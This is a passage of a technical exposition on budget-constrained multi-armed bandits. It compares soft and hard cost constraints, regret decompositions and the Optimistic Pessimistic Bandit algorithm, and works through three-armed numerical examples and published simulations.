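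If a learner plays arm 3 in every fifth round and arm 2 otherwise, each of the first four rounds is 0.1 under budget and the fifth is 0.4 over. The signed violation over the five rounds is zero, but the positive violation is 0.4, or 0.08 per round. This schedule compares with two others over 10,000 rounds as follows.

| Schedule | Signed violation | Positive violation | Highest running total of $v_t$ |
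|---|---|---|---|
| The 0.8–0.2 mixture in every round | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arm 2 four times, then arm 3, repeated | 0 | 800 | 0 |
| Arm 3 for 2,000 rounds, then arm 2 | 0 | 800 | 800 |

All three have the same expected total reward and the same signed violation at the end of the run. Positive violation separates the mixture from the other two, but it is the same for the repeated block and the 2,000 early rounds of arm 3. The running total is a better measure for someone worried about a long period of overspending.

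It is debatable whether the repeated block does more harm than the mixture. If patients arrive in no particular order, each has a one-in-five chance of getting arm 3 under either schedule. But anyone who knows the block schedule can be certain that the fifth patient will get the harsher treatment, and a clinic could choose who that patient is. Positive violation measures the expected cost just before each draw, given that round's policy.

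Under Bollini and colleagues' soft constraints, the learner may exceed the budget, but its total positive violation must grow more slowly than the number of rounds. The repeated block fails because its violation grows as 0.08T. A violation that grew as √T would pass. If it were 100 after 10,000 rounds, it would be 1,000 after a million, and the average per round would fall from 0.01 to 0.001. The total alone doesn't determine how the excess is spread across rounds, since a violation of 100 could come from exceeding the budget by 0.01 in every round or from playing arm 3 alone for 250 rounds.

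Under a hard constraint, the policies in all T rounds must be simultaneously feasible with high probability, say 0.95. This probability is over the data the learner uses for its estimates, not the draw of an arm. In 95 per cent of runs, every policy has a true expected cost of at most 0.4, but the learner may still pull arm 3 in any of those runs.

A hard constraint gives no protection in the remaining 5 per cent of runs. Costs are at most 1, so a policy can exceed the budget by up to 0.6 in each round, and the guarantee alone limits the average positive violation only to 0.05 × 0.6 × 10,000 = 300. If the learner lowers the permitted failure probability to one in 10,000, the limit falls to 0.6. Wu and colleagues also set this probability to one over the number of rounds, to turn their high-probability guarantee into one about averages. In the running example, lowering the probability makes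 the confidence intervals only about a fifth wider.

### Is a limit on expected cost enough protection?

The case for limiting only the expected cost is strongest when the harms are small, frequent and interchangeable. A company that sends notifications to 10,000 customers under the optimal mixture can expect about 4,000 opt-outs, give or take a hundred. If it loses the same amount from each opt-out, it has no reason to care which customers received the more aggressive notifications. Limiting the expected cost of every arm would reduce its reward from 0.58 to 0.50, a loss of 14 per cent, for no benefit that it values. Similarly, Pacchiano and colleagues introduce the expected-cost version because the stricter requirement often leads to overly conservative strategies.

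The main objection, already raised for the drug, is that mild outcomes for other patients do not undo a severe harm. The average also does not show how the harm is distributed. Arm 2 alone exposes everyone to a mean cost of 0.3, while the optimal mixture exposes a fifth of people to 0.8, and both satisfy the budget. Pacchiano and colleagues accept in their conclusions that an expected-cost limit is not enough to ensure safety in some problems, and they offer the limit on the pulled arm for those cases.

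Before giving up the average, though, we can check whether the cost measures the right thing. Suppose harm grows as the square of an arm's mean cost, so that arm 3 is about seven times as harmful as arm 2. If the budget becomes 0.4² = 0.16, the best policy plays arm 3 with probability 0.127 instead of 0.2 and earns 0.551. This loses less reward than banning arm 3. But an average of squared costs still assumes that some number of mild harms is as bad as one severe harm, and people who reject that assumption will still want a limit on each pull.

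Another option adds a limit on the worst outcomes, usually through the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over some worst fraction of cases. Suppose the mean cost of the arm pulled, averaged over the worst tenth of draws, can be at most 0.5. If the learner plays arm 3 with probability *p* below 0.1 and arm 2 otherwise, this average is 0.3 + 5*p*, so *p* can be at most 0.04 and the reward is 0.516. The learner loses four fifths of the reward that mixing had gained over playing arm 2 alone.

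A tail limit on observed costs would not work here. Costs are either 0 or 1, and arms 1, 2 and 3 all have an average cost of 1 in their worst tenth of pulls. Such a limit can only distinguish between arms when the costs reflect how severe each harm is.

### Why a learner can't keep every pull within budget

If the limit applies to the pulled arm, a learner with unrelated arms also can't safely find out which arms qualify. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that pulling the safe arm gives no information about any other arm. The learner can only find out the cost of arm 2 by pulling it, and that pull may break the limit.

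We can make this precise by comparing the running example with a second case in which arm 2 has a mean cost of 0.5 and everything else is the same. In the second case arms 2 and 3 are both over the budget, so a learner that must keep every pull within the budget with probability 0.95 can have at most a 5 per cent chance of ever pulling either of them. Until it pulls one of them, it sees only arm 1's rewards and costs, which look the same in both cases. The same 5 per cent limit therefore applies in the running example. With probability at least 0.95 the learner plays arm 1 in all 10,000 rounds and earns 0.2 per round when it could have earned 0.5. The loss is 3,000 in expected reward, and it doubles if the run is twice as long.

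Limiting the expected cost avoids this problem, because the learner can give an untried arm a small probability. That arm costs at most 1, so if the learner plays it with probability *p* and arm 1 otherwise, the expected cost is at most 0.1 + 0.9*p*. This stays within the budget of 0.4 as long as *p* is at most one third. The learner can therefore collect about 100 observations of arm 2 in its first 300 rounds without using an infeasible policy. If these show that arm 2 costs at most 0.62, as in the earlier confidence interval, the learner can raise the probability to about 0.58.

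The objection about severe harms applies here too. The learner can stay within the budget only because the budget allows it to expose up to a third of people to an arm whose cost might be 1. That exposure may be unacceptable even if the average cost is acceptable, and a trial of an untested drug would probably need a stricter limit.

The tail limit described above is also a compromise on learning, which it slows but does not prevent. An untried arm that might cost 1 can be played with a probability of about 0.044, so 100 observations take about 2,250 rounds instead of 300.

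### What changes when the arms are related

A learner can sometimes keep every pull within the budget if its actions share a structure. In a linear bandit, each action is a list of numbers *x*, such as the doses of two drugs. Its mean cost is a weighted sum of those numbers, with the same unknown weights for every action. The mean reward is also a weighted sum, with its own weights. Observing one action therefore gives information about others.

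Pacchiano and colleagues combine this with a condition on which actions are available. For every action *x*, all the points on the straight line between the safe action $x_0$ and *x* must be available too. A set with this property is star-convex around $x_0$. The learner can then take a small step from the safe action towards an unfamiliar one. If it goes a fraction γ of the way, the mean cost is

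$$(1-\gamma)\,c_0 + \gamma\, c(x),$$

where $c_0$ is the cost of the safe action and $c(x)$ is the cost of the unfamiliar one. This is the same formula as for a random mixture, so with a safe cost of 0.1 the learner can again go one third of the way without exceeding 0.4. The difference is that it now takes a single intermediate action whose own mean cost is within the budget, and nobody has to receive the extreme one.

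Keeping every pull within the budget gives the learner less precise information. Suppose the step of one third has an average cost of 0.333, which is 0.233 above the safe action. The full step should then cost 0.1 + 3 × 0.233, or about 0.8. Multiplying by three also triples the error, so the learner needs nine times as many observations as if it had tried the full step directly. A learner that randomises between unrelated arms observes the untried arm in a third of its rounds, so it needs only three times as many rounds. If the observations are equally noisy, the learner that keeps every pull within the budget therefore learns about three times more slowly at the start.

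Star-convexity is enough for safe exploration, but it may not recover the reward that mixing provides. Suppose the learner can play the three arms of the running example, any blend of arms 1 and 2, and any blend of arms 1 and 3. The best action within the budget still earns only 0.5. If the learner can also blend arms 2 and 3, it can play 80% arm 2 and 20% arm 3, which has a mean cost of exactly 0.4 and a mean reward of 0.58 in every round. The stricter requirement then no longer reduces the best attainable reward.

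All of this requires that intermediate actions be available and that costs be linear across them. A website can't show a third of an advertisement, for example. A doctor can give a third of the extra dose, but side effects may not grow in proportion to it. Pacchiano and colleagues note that the method doesn't extend to their more general setting with nonlinear rewards and costs, where blends of two actions need not exist. In that setting, the learner may never have a safe way to find out that an action costs less than the budget.

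## Pseudo-regret against a randomised benchmark

A learner that starts without knowing the means can't play the best policy from the first round, and regret measures how much reward it loses as a result. Let $r^*$ be the value of the linear program, which is the highest expected reward that a feasible policy can earn in one round (0.58 in the running example). The pseudo-regret after T rounds is

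$$R(T) = T\,r^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{a=1}^{K} \pi_t(a)\, r_a .$$

Suppose the learner plays arm 1 for 1,000 rounds and the optimal mixture from then on. It loses 0.38 in each of the first 1,000 rounds and nothing afterwards, so its pseudo-regret stays at 380 however long the run lasts. If it always plays arm 1, its pseudo-regret is 0.38T. The usual aim is for regret to grow more slowly than T, so that the average loss per round falls towards zero.

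The "pseudo" refers to the use of expected rewards. Realised regret subtracts the observed rewards from $T r^*$, so it also depends on luck. A learner that played the optimal mixture throughout would have zero pseudo-regret. But if every reward is 0 or 1, its realised regret after 10,000 rounds would have a standard deviation of about 49 and would be negative in about half of runs.

Pseudo-regret still varies between runs because the learner chooses its policies based on what it has observed. Averaging pseudo-regret over all possible runs gives the expected regret. Realised regret has the same average because the luck in it averages out to zero.

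### Choosing the benchmark

A simpler benchmark would be the best single arm within the budget, which is arm 2. A learner that plays arm 2 in every round has no regret against this benchmark, but it loses 0.08 per round against the optimal mixture, or 800 over 10,000 rounds. So a learner can have zero regret against the best single arm while its loss against the optimal mixture grows in proportion to T.

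The single-arm benchmark is appropriate when the budget limits every arm pulled, because the learner is not allowed to use the mixture. Pacchiano and colleagues (2024) use it in that case, and compare the learner with the best feasible policy when the budget limits only the policy's expected cost.

With a per-round budget on expected cost, $T r^*$ is exactly what a fully informed learner can expect to earn. If the budget limits a total, even the best policy may earn less than $T r^*$. Liu and colleagues use $T r^*$ for constraints on the whole run because no policy can earn more. Elumar and colleagues would prefer to compare their learner with the best policy that respects their limit on the running total, but that policy is hard to characterise, so they also use the linear program. In these settings, a learner can have positive regret without making any mistakes. One example is the loss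 of about 28 when a fixed supply of 4,000 sometimes runs out early.

### Splitting the regret of one round

The price of the budget, λ* (0.8 in the running example), lets us charge each arm for the budget it uses, which leaves a net value of $r_a - \lambda^* c_a$. This is 0.12 for arm 1 and 0.26 for arms 2 and 3. Let *M* be the highest net value,

$$M = \max_a\,(r_a - \lambda^* c_a) .$$

The lowest ceiling in the dual problem is $M + \lambda^*\tau$, and by duality it equals $r^*$. In the example, 0.26 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.58. The regret of a round in which the learner plays π is then

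$$\begin{aligned} r^* - \sum_a \pi_a r_a &= M + \lambda^*\tau - \sum_a \pi_a r_a \\ &= \sum_a \pi_a\bigl[M - (r_a - \lambda^* c_a)\bigr] + \lambda^*\Bigl(\tau - \sum_a \pi_a c_a\Bigr) . \end{aligned}$$

The second line adds and subtracts λ* times the policy's expected cost, and uses the fact that the probabilities sum to 1. Its first term is the loss from inferior arms, those with a net value below *M*. Its second term is λ* times the unspent budget. This is again the identity that Burnetas and colleagues derived for known costs, but the algebra doesn't depend on what the learner knows. The identity also holds for policies that exceed the budget.

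| Policy | Loss from inferior arms | Price of unspent budget | Regret per round | Excess over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 alone | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Arm 2 alone | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Arm 3 alone | 0 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0.40 |
| Arms 1 and 3, half each | 0.07 | −0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Arm 2 at 0.9, arm 3 at 0.1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |

Subtracting each policy's expected reward from 0.58 gives the same regret. A learner that relies on arm 1, its safe arm, loses reward mainly because it leaves three quarters of the budget unspent.

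If more than one price is optimal, each gives the correct total regret but may divide it differently between inferior arms and unspent budget. With a budget of 0.3, playing arm 1 loses 0.3 per round. At a price of 0.8, the inferior arm accounts for 0.14 of this loss and unspent budget for 0.16, while at a price of 1.5 unspent budget accounts for all of it.

Adding up the identity over a whole run gives

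$$R(T) = \sum_a \varphi_a N_a - \lambda^* \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t ,$$

where $\varphi_a$ (the square bracket above) is the reduced cost of arm *a*, $N_a = \sum_t \pi_t(a)$ is the total probability that the learner has given to it, and $v_t$ is, as before, the excess over the budget in round *t*.

Li, Sun and Ye (2021), in *The Symmetry between Arms and Knapsacks*, prove a similar result for fixed supplies of several resources. The regret is at most the loss from inferior arms plus the value of any resources left at the end. They warn that the second part "can easily be overlooked". If two resources are scarce, the run ends when either is used up, and the learner wastes what is left of the other.

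### Why regret needs a violation figure beside it

Always playing arm 3 gives a pseudo-regret of −3,200 over 10,000 rounds. Judged by regret alone, this policy beats the best feasible policy, but it exceeds the budget by 0.4 in every round. Exceeding the budget doesn't always make regret negative. An even split between arms 1 and 3 also exceeds the budget, but it earns less than the optimal mixture.

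Gains from breaking the budget can also offset losses in other rounds. Suppose the learner plays arm 1 in 4,571 rounds, losing 0.38 each time, and arm 3 in the other 5,429, gaining 0.32 each time. These cancel, so its pseudo-regret is about zero, although it never plays a good feasible policy. Its positive violation, which counts only the excesses over the budget, is about 2,170.

The loss from inferior arms is never negative, so the identity implies that regret is at least −λ* times the signed violation, in which savings offset excesses. If the signed violation is at most 100, pseudo-regret in the running example is at least −80. The multiplier λ* measures only the reward that extra budget would bring, not the harm to a patient or the cost of losing a customer, so using it to combine regret and violation into a single score could make a harmful learner look acceptable.

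When every policy is feasible, neither term of the identity can be negative, so a low regret requires both to be low. If a learner meets the budget in all 10,000 rounds and has a pseudo-regret of 100, the probabilities it gave arm 1 sum to at most 100/0.14, or about 714, and it left at most 100/0.8 = 125 units of budget unspent.

### The right arms in the wrong proportions

In an ordinary bandit problem, a learner stops losing reward once it plays only the best arm. Here, a learner that plays only arms 2 and 3 can still lose reward in every round. If it plays them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, it loses 0.04 per round, all because it leaves some of the budget unspent.

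The learner needs accurate costs to play the arms in the right proportions. Suppose its only error is to estimate the cost of arm 3 at 0.9 instead of 0.8. It will play arm 3 with probability 1/6, for a true expected cost of about 0.383, and its pseudo-regret over 10,000 rounds will be about 133. If it instead estimates the cost at 0.7, it will play arm 3 with probability 0.25. Its pseudo-regret will then be −200, but its expected cost will exceed the budget by 0.025 in every round, or 250 in total.

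When the error in the cost is small, the loss or excess is roughly proportional to it. Reducing either to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many observations, because confidence widths shrink as one over the square root of the number of pulls. Burnetas and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming the costs are known, so a learner that has found the right pair of arms can calculate the exact proportions.

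A learner with a fixed supply can also correct its proportions later. The algorithm of Li and colleagues first identifies the arms in the best policy and the resources that limit it, then keeps adjusting how it plays those arms to use up the resources. A learner with a per-round budget can't do this, because unspent budget doesn't carry over.

### What drawing an arm adds

Pseudo-regret gives the learner credit for the policy's expected reward, whichever arm it then draws. If $a_t$ is the arm drawn in round *t* and $X_t$ the reward observed, the realised regret is

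$$T r^* - \sum_t X_t = R(T) + \sum_t \Bigl(\sum_a \pi_t(a)\, r_a - r_{a_t}\Bigr) + \sum_t \bigl(r_{a_t} - X_t\bigr) .$$

The middle sum is the sampling term. Under the optimal mixture, drawing arm 2 adds 0.08 to it and drawing arm 3 subtracts 0.32. Arm 2 is four times as likely as arm 3, so the average change is zero. The sampling term is therefore a martingale, which is a running total whose next change averages zero given everything that has happened so far.

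In this case the sampling term has a standard deviation of 0.16 per round. Over T independent draws that becomes 0.16√T, which is 16 after 10,000 rounds and 160 after a million. If rewards are 0 or 1, the noise in them has a standard deviation of about 47 after 10,000 rounds. The two together give the 49 mentioned earlier.

The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a version of Hoeffding's inequality for martingales, still bounds the sampling term when the policies change from round to round. Mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the term exceeds $\sqrt{T\log(1/\delta)/2}$ with probability at most δ. For 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 122. The fixed blocks of Burnetas and colleagues have no sampling term because the choice of arm isn't random.

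Sampling also matters in proofs about pseudo-regret, because the learner gets data only on the arm it draws. In their 2020 paper, Pacchiano and colleagues bound the pseudo-regret of their algorithm by a multiple of the average confidence width under each policy, summed over the rounds. These widths shrink only when the learner pulls the arms concerned. The proof therefore replaces each average by the width of the arm drawn, and uses a martingale argument to limit the difference. If ε is the total permitted failure probability and δ′ = ε/(4KT), the two parts of the bound are

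$$2\sqrt{2KT\log(1/\delta')} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 4\sqrt{T\log(2/\epsilon)\log(1/\delta')} .$$

The first term is for the widths of the arms drawn, and the second is the allowance for sampling. With three arms, 10,000 rounds and ε = 0.05, they are about 1,880 and 2,940, before multiplying by a further factor that depends on the safe arm. The allowance for sampling is larger whenever there are seven arms or fewer.

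The bound is probably far too loose, because the proof allows the difference in every round to be as large as twice the width after a single pull, although the widths of frequently pulled arms soon become much smaller. This makes the bound larger but does not change its rate of growth, since both parts grow as √T up to logarithmic factors.

### Guarantees on average and guarantees for most runs

Some theorems bound the expected regret, while others give a bound that holds in, say, 95 per cent of runs. The guarantee on the budget can take either form, or it can hold in every run.

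| Work | Regret | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Pacchiano and colleagues | Pseudo-regret, with high probability | Expected cost of every policy, with high probability |
| Burnetas and colleagues | In expectation | Average cost up to every round, in every run |
| Liu and colleagues, UCB-LP | In expectation | Total over the run, in expectation |
| Liu and colleagues, UCB-PLLP | In expectation | Total up to every round, with high probability |
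| Elumar and colleagues | In expectation | Total observed cost up to every round, in every run |

UCB-LP solves a linear program in every round, using upper confidence bounds for the rewards. UCB-PLLP is a version that needs less computation. Both are given the constraints in advance and learn only the rewards.

Pacchiano and colleagues (2024) call their constraint one "in expectation", but the expectation is only over the draw of an arm from the policy. In the terms used earlier, it is a hard constraint.

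A guarantee in expectation can be very weak by itself. For example, a learner could make one random choice at the start, playing arm 2 for all 10,000 rounds with probability 0.8 and arm 3 for all of them with probability 0.2. Its pseudo-regret is 800 if it plays arm 2 and −3,200 if it plays arm 3, and its signed violation is −1,000 or 4,000, so both are zero in expectation. Yet the learner either leaves a quarter of the budget unused in every round or spends twice the budget in every round.

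This can't happen if every policy is feasible, because pseudo-regret is then never negative and good runs can't cancel bad ones. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average, then implies that if the expected pseudo-regret is 100, the chance of it reaching 2,000 is at most 5 per cent.

Converting a high-probability guarantee into one in expectation is easier, and works as it did for violation. No policy in the running example loses more than 0.38 per round, so if a guarantee fails in 5 per cent of runs, those runs add at most 0.05 × 3,800 = 190 to the expected pseudo-regret.

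## Staying within budget while learning: optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

Under a hard constraint, a learner can't find out by trial and error which policies exceed the budget, because every policy it plays, including the first, has to be feasible. Its pseudo-regret should still grow more slowly than T. In 2020, Pacchiano and colleagues introduced an algorithm that meets both requirements, the Optimistic Pessimistic Bandit algorithm (OPB), and their 2024 paper improved its guarantee. OPB uses the upper end of the confidence interval for both rewards and costs. This makes it optimistic about rewards, which gives the learner a reason to try arms it knows little about, and pessimistic about costs, which limits how often it may try them.

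### The algorithm

The learner starts with the budget τ, the safe arm's mean reward $r_1$ and mean cost $c_1$, and two scaling factors, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_c$, both at least 1. In each round it does the following.

1. For every arm, it computes the average reward $\hat r_a$, the average cost $\hat c_a$ and the confidence width $\beta_a = \sqrt{2\log(1/\delta')/T_a}$ from the $T_a$ pulls so far.
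2. It forms the upper bounds $u^r_a = \hat r_a + \alpha_r\beta_a$ for the reward and $u^c_a = \hat c_a + \alpha_c\beta_a$ for the cost. For the safe arm it can use the known values.
3. It solves the linear program
$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_a \pi_a u^r_a \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a \pi_a u^c_a \le \tau ,$$
where π is a probability distribution over the arms.
4. It draws an arm from the solution, pulls it and records the reward and cost.

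This is the program for known means with upper bounds in their place, so some solution again uses at most two arms, and the learner can find it by checking single arms and pairs. Early on, the upper bound on the cost of every unfamiliar arm is above τ. The learner can then only mix the safe arm with one other arm, and it can give arm *a* a probability of at most $(\tau - c_1)/(u^c_a - c_1)$. It chooses the arm with the highest ratio

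$$\frac{u^r_a - r_1}{u^c_a - c_1} ,$$

which is the extra reward the arm might bring per unit of extra cost it might have.

Pacchiano and colleagues set $\alpha_c$ to 1, so the cost bound is the ordinary end of the interval. They make $\alpha_r$ larger (6.33 in the running example) because the regret proof depends on this asymmetry.

### Arms that the learner has never pulled

The formula for the width divides by the number of pulls, so it is undefined for an untried arm. Both papers set the width to zero in that case. An implementation that follows this literally will go wrong, because a width of zero normally means the learner knows the mean exactly.

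Suppose a programmer also starts all the averages at zero. Arms 2 and 3 then appear to earn nothing and cost nothing, so the learner always chooses arm 1, with its reward of 0.2, and never tries the others. The result is worse if the programmer starts the reward averages high but leaves the cost averages at zero, because an untried arm then appears to have a high reward and no cost, and the learner gives it probability 1. If that arm is arm 3, the first policy has an expected cost of 0.8, twice the budget.

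A safe implementation has to assume that an untried arm costs 1, the highest possible value. In the first round, this limits the total probability of the untried arms to one third, as calculated earlier. The learner can give all of it to one arm or divide it between the two. Even if arm 3 gets all of it, the true expected cost is only 0.33.

It also makes sense to cap the cost bound at 1 in later rounds. In a run of 10,000 rounds with a total failure probability of 0.05, the width after a single pull is 5.4. Without a cap, one pull of arm 2 would reduce its permitted probability from one third to about 0.05, even though the learner would know more about the arm. With the cap, the permitted probability never falls below one third. If the average cost of arm 2 stays at its true value of 0.3, the permitted probability changes as follows.

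| Pulls of arm 2 | Width | Upper bound on its cost | Highest probability when mixed with arm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| 400 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 1,600 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| 2,940 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1 |

So the learner needs almost 3,000 pulls before it can play arm 2 alone, although arm 2 was within the budget all along.

### Why every policy is feasible

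The safety proof is short. Suppose every confidence interval contains its true mean in every round, which happens with high probability when δ′ is the total failure probability δ divided by 4KT. Then each arm's true cost is at most its upper bound, and

$$\sum_a \pi_t(a)\, c_a \ \le\ \sum_a \pi_t(a)\, u^c_a \ \le\ \tau .$$

The program always has a solution, because playing only the safe arm satisfies its constraints. The argument doesn't use the rewards, so the learner can overestimate them by any amount without risking a breach of the budget.

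The guarantee reduces reward because the learner has to leave part of the budget unspent to allow for its uncertainty about costs. Suppose that after 8,000 pulls of arm 2 and 2,000 pulls of arm 3, both averages are exactly right. The cost bounds are still 0.36 and 0.92, so the program gives arm 3 a probability of 0.07 instead of 0.2. The policy's true cost is 0.335, and it earns 0.052 less reward per round, entirely because of the unspent budget.

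### When the best policy looks unaffordable

In an ordinary bandit, choosing the arm with the highest upper bound ensures optimism, because that bound is never below the best arm's true mean. With a budget, this can fail because the pessimistic cost estimates may rule out the best policy, leaving a smaller set that might contain no policy as good.

In the running example, suppose the averages for arms 2 and 3 are exactly right and both arms have the same width. The table gives the highest optimistic reward of any policy that passes the pessimistic cost test. The best policy's true reward is 0.58.

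| Width | With $\alpha_r = 1$ | With $\alpha_r = 6.33$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.600 | 1.133 |
| 0.2 | 0.575 | 1.375 |
| 0.3 | 0.560 | 1.520 |

With $\alpha_r = 1$, the learner's most favourable estimate falls below 0.58 once the widths reach 0.2. Uncertainty should also make an arm more attractive to explore, but here it makes arm 2 less attractive. The wider interval lowers the probability the learner may give arm 2, and the reward bonus is too small to compensate.

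This can trap a learner permanently. For example, a fourth arm might have cost 0.4 and reward 0.57, both of which the learner already knows almost exactly, while its widths for arms 2 and 3 are still 0.3. The learner compares 0.57 with 0.56 and plays the fourth arm, perhaps with a little of arm 1 to allow for the remaining uncertainty about cost. It gets no new data on arms 2 and 3, so the comparison never changes and it loses at least 0.01 in every round from then on. Capping the reward bound at 1 can also trap the learner. In the first round, an untried arm with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 gives an optimistic total of only 0.2 × 2/3 + 1/3 = 0.47.

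Pacchiano and colleagues solve this by making the reward bonus large enough to make up for the missing budget. Their proof mixes the best policy π* with the safe arm until the mixture passes the cost test. Let $G = \tau - c_1$ be the safety gap, and let *W* be the average width of the arms' confidence intervals under π*, counting the safe arm's width as zero. Suppose that $\alpha_c = 1$ and that every interval contains its true mean.

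1. An average can overstate a cost by one width, and the learner adds another. The pessimistic cost of π* is therefore at most $\tau + 2W$.
2. Play π* with probability γ and the safe arm otherwise. The pessimistic cost of this mixture is at most $c_1 + \gamma(G + 2W)$, which fits the budget if $\gamma = G/(G+2W)$.
3. The mixture's true reward is lower than $r^*$ by $(1-\gamma)(r^* - r_1)$.
4. An average can understate a reward by one width, and the learner adds $\alpha_r$ widths. The mixture's optimistic reward therefore exceeds its true reward by at least $\gamma(\alpha_r - 1)W$.
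5. This bonus covers the loss in step 3 if $(\alpha_r - 1)W \ge \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}(r^* - r_1)$. Since $(1-\gamma)/\gamma = 2W/G$, the width cancels and the condition becomes
$$\alpha_r \ \ge\ 1 + \frac{2(r^* - r_1)}{\tau - c_1} .$$

The learner doesn't know $r^*$, but it can't be more than 1, so the choice

$$\alpha_r = 1 + \frac{2(1 - r_1)}{\tau - c_1}$$

always works. OPB never has to compute the mixture. It is enough that the mixture is one of the policies OPB could have chosen, because the policy it does choose has an optimistic reward at least as high.

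As a numerical check, suppose the widths are 0.3 and both average costs are too high by a full width. Without the cap, the pessimistic cost of the best policy is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0, so γ is 0.3/0.9, or one third. The mixture's true expected reward is 0.327, which is 0.253 less than the best policy's. The smallest factor that satisfies the condition is 3.53, which gives a bonus of exactly 0.253 even when the average rewards are too low by a full width. The factor the learner can compute in advance is 6.33, which gives a bonus of 0.533.

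In the plane of costs and rewards, the fraction $(r^* - r_1)/(\tau - c_1)$ in the formula is the slope of the line from arm 1 to the best policy, here 0.38/0.3 = 1.27. The upper boundary of the feasible rewards never lies below this line, so each unit of budget the learner loses to uncertainty lowers its reward by at most 1.27. The costs can look too high by two confidence widths, so the reward bonus adds back twice the slope for each width. The budget's shadow price, 0.8, would not be a safe substitute for the slope, because it gives the value of a small change in the budget and the first units are worth more.

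In their 2020 version, Pacchiano and colleagues ignored the safe arm's contribution to the mixture's reward, which gave $\alpha_r = 1 + 2/(\tau - c_1)$, or 7.67 in the example. The difference between the two factors is larger when the safe arm earns more. If arm 1 earned 0.5, the newer factor would be 4.33 and the older one would still be 7.67.

### Adding up the widths

Once optimism holds, the regret of a round is at most the difference between the optimistic and the true reward of the policy played. An average reward can exceed the true mean by one width and the learner adds $\alpha_r$ more, so

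$$r^* - \sum_a \pi_t(a)\, r_a \ \le\ (\alpha_r + 1) \sum_a \pi_t(a)\, \beta_a .$$

The remaining task is to add up the widths. After *n* pulls, an arm's width is $\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta')}$ divided by $\sqrt{n}$. The sum of $1/\sqrt{n}$ over the first *N* pulls is at most $2\sqrt{N}$, so an arm that the learner pulls $N_a$ times contributes at most $2\sqrt{2N_a\log(1/\delta')}$. The pulls of all K arms add up to T, and the total is largest when every arm gets the same share, which gives $2\sqrt{2KT\log(1/\delta')}$. To this the proof adds the allowance for drawing arms at random. The result is

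$$R(T) \le (\alpha_r + 1)\Bigl(2\sqrt{2KT\log\tfrac{4KT}{\delta}} + 4\sqrt{T\log\tfrac{2}{\delta}\,\log\tfrac{4KT}{\delta}}\Bigr) .$$

The theorems in both papers print $\alpha_r$ in front where their own proofs give $\alpha_r + 1$. This looks like a slip. It doesn't affect the order of the bound, which is

$$\Bigl(1 + \frac{1 - r_1}{\tau - c_1}\Bigr)\sqrt{KT}$$

up to logarithmic factors. With several budgets, each with its own cost, the smallest safety gap takes the place of $\tau - c_1$. Whether any algorithm can avoid dividing by the gap is a question for lower bounds.

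The analysis for separate arms also gives a tighter bound than the more general one for linear bandits, which Pacchiano and colleagues prove first. A problem with K arms is a linear bandit in which each action is a list of K numbers, but applying the linear result directly gives a bound of $K\sqrt{T}$ instead of $\sqrt{KT}$. With a hundred arms, that is ten times larger. The linear algorithm can also be hard to run, because its cost test no longer reduces to a linear program.

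### What the bound promises in numbers

In the running example, with δ = 0.05, dividing the bound by the number of rounds gives the following limits on the average loss.

| Rounds | Printed bound, per round | Bound from the proof, per round | Always playing arm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.05 | 3.54 | 0.38 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.039 | 0.045 | 0.38 |

Over 10,000 rounds the bound is uninformative, because it exceeds 0.38 per round, the most any feasible policy can lose. The printed version guarantees more reward than arm 1 only after about 850,000 rounds, and the version from the proof only after about 1.15 million. The bound is therefore of some use to a company sending a hundred million notifications, but not to a clinical trial with a few thousand patients.

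OPB probably does much better than the bound in practice. Suppose that after a million rounds the learner has pulled arms 2 and 3 in the right proportions and its averages are correct. It would then play arm 3 with probability 0.184 and lose about 0.007 per round, by the same calculation as before. Its average loss over the whole run would be higher, because it loses more in the early rounds, but the bound of 0.35 seems very pessimistic. The bound has to cover every problem with three arms and this safe arm, including those where the averages are wrong in the worst direction, and its allowance for random draws is loose. It shows that the loss per round shrinks roughly as one over the square root of T, but it is little help in deciding whether OPB is worth using for a given number of rounds.

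### What the simulations tested

Pacchiano and colleagues ran OPB on the four-armed problem described earlier, in which arm 4 has the highest reward, 0.7, and a cost of only 0.2. Arm 1, with reward 0.1 and cost 0, was the safe arm. They tested several budgets and averaged the results over ten runs for each. OPB stayed within the budget, and its reward approached the best possible. Its regret grew as they reduced the budget, and they took this as evidence that the safety gap measures the problem's difficulty.

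The experiment in the 2024 paper doesn't test mixing, because the best policy at every reported budget (0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2) is to play arm 4 in every round. The rise in regret is also hard to attribute to the safety gap alone. Lowering the budget from 0.8 to 0.2 reduces the gap from 0.8 to 0.2, but it also reduces the margin between arm 4's cost and the budget from 0.6 to zero. With a budget of 0.8, the learner can play arm 4 alone as soon as its width falls below about 0.6. With a budget of 0.2, the learner can never be sure that arm 4 is within budget, so it must always mix in some of arm 1. Even when the width is down to 0.05, it can play arm 4 with a probability of only 0.8 and loses 0.12 per round. A better test would vary the safe arm's cost and keep the budget fixed.

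In a second set of experiments, Pacchiano and colleagues generated random problems with 5, 10 and 20 arms. The safe arm had reward 0 and cost 0, and they drew the other means uniformly between 0 and 1. For each number of arms they used budgets of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, with ten random problems per setting. Regret again rose as the budget fell.

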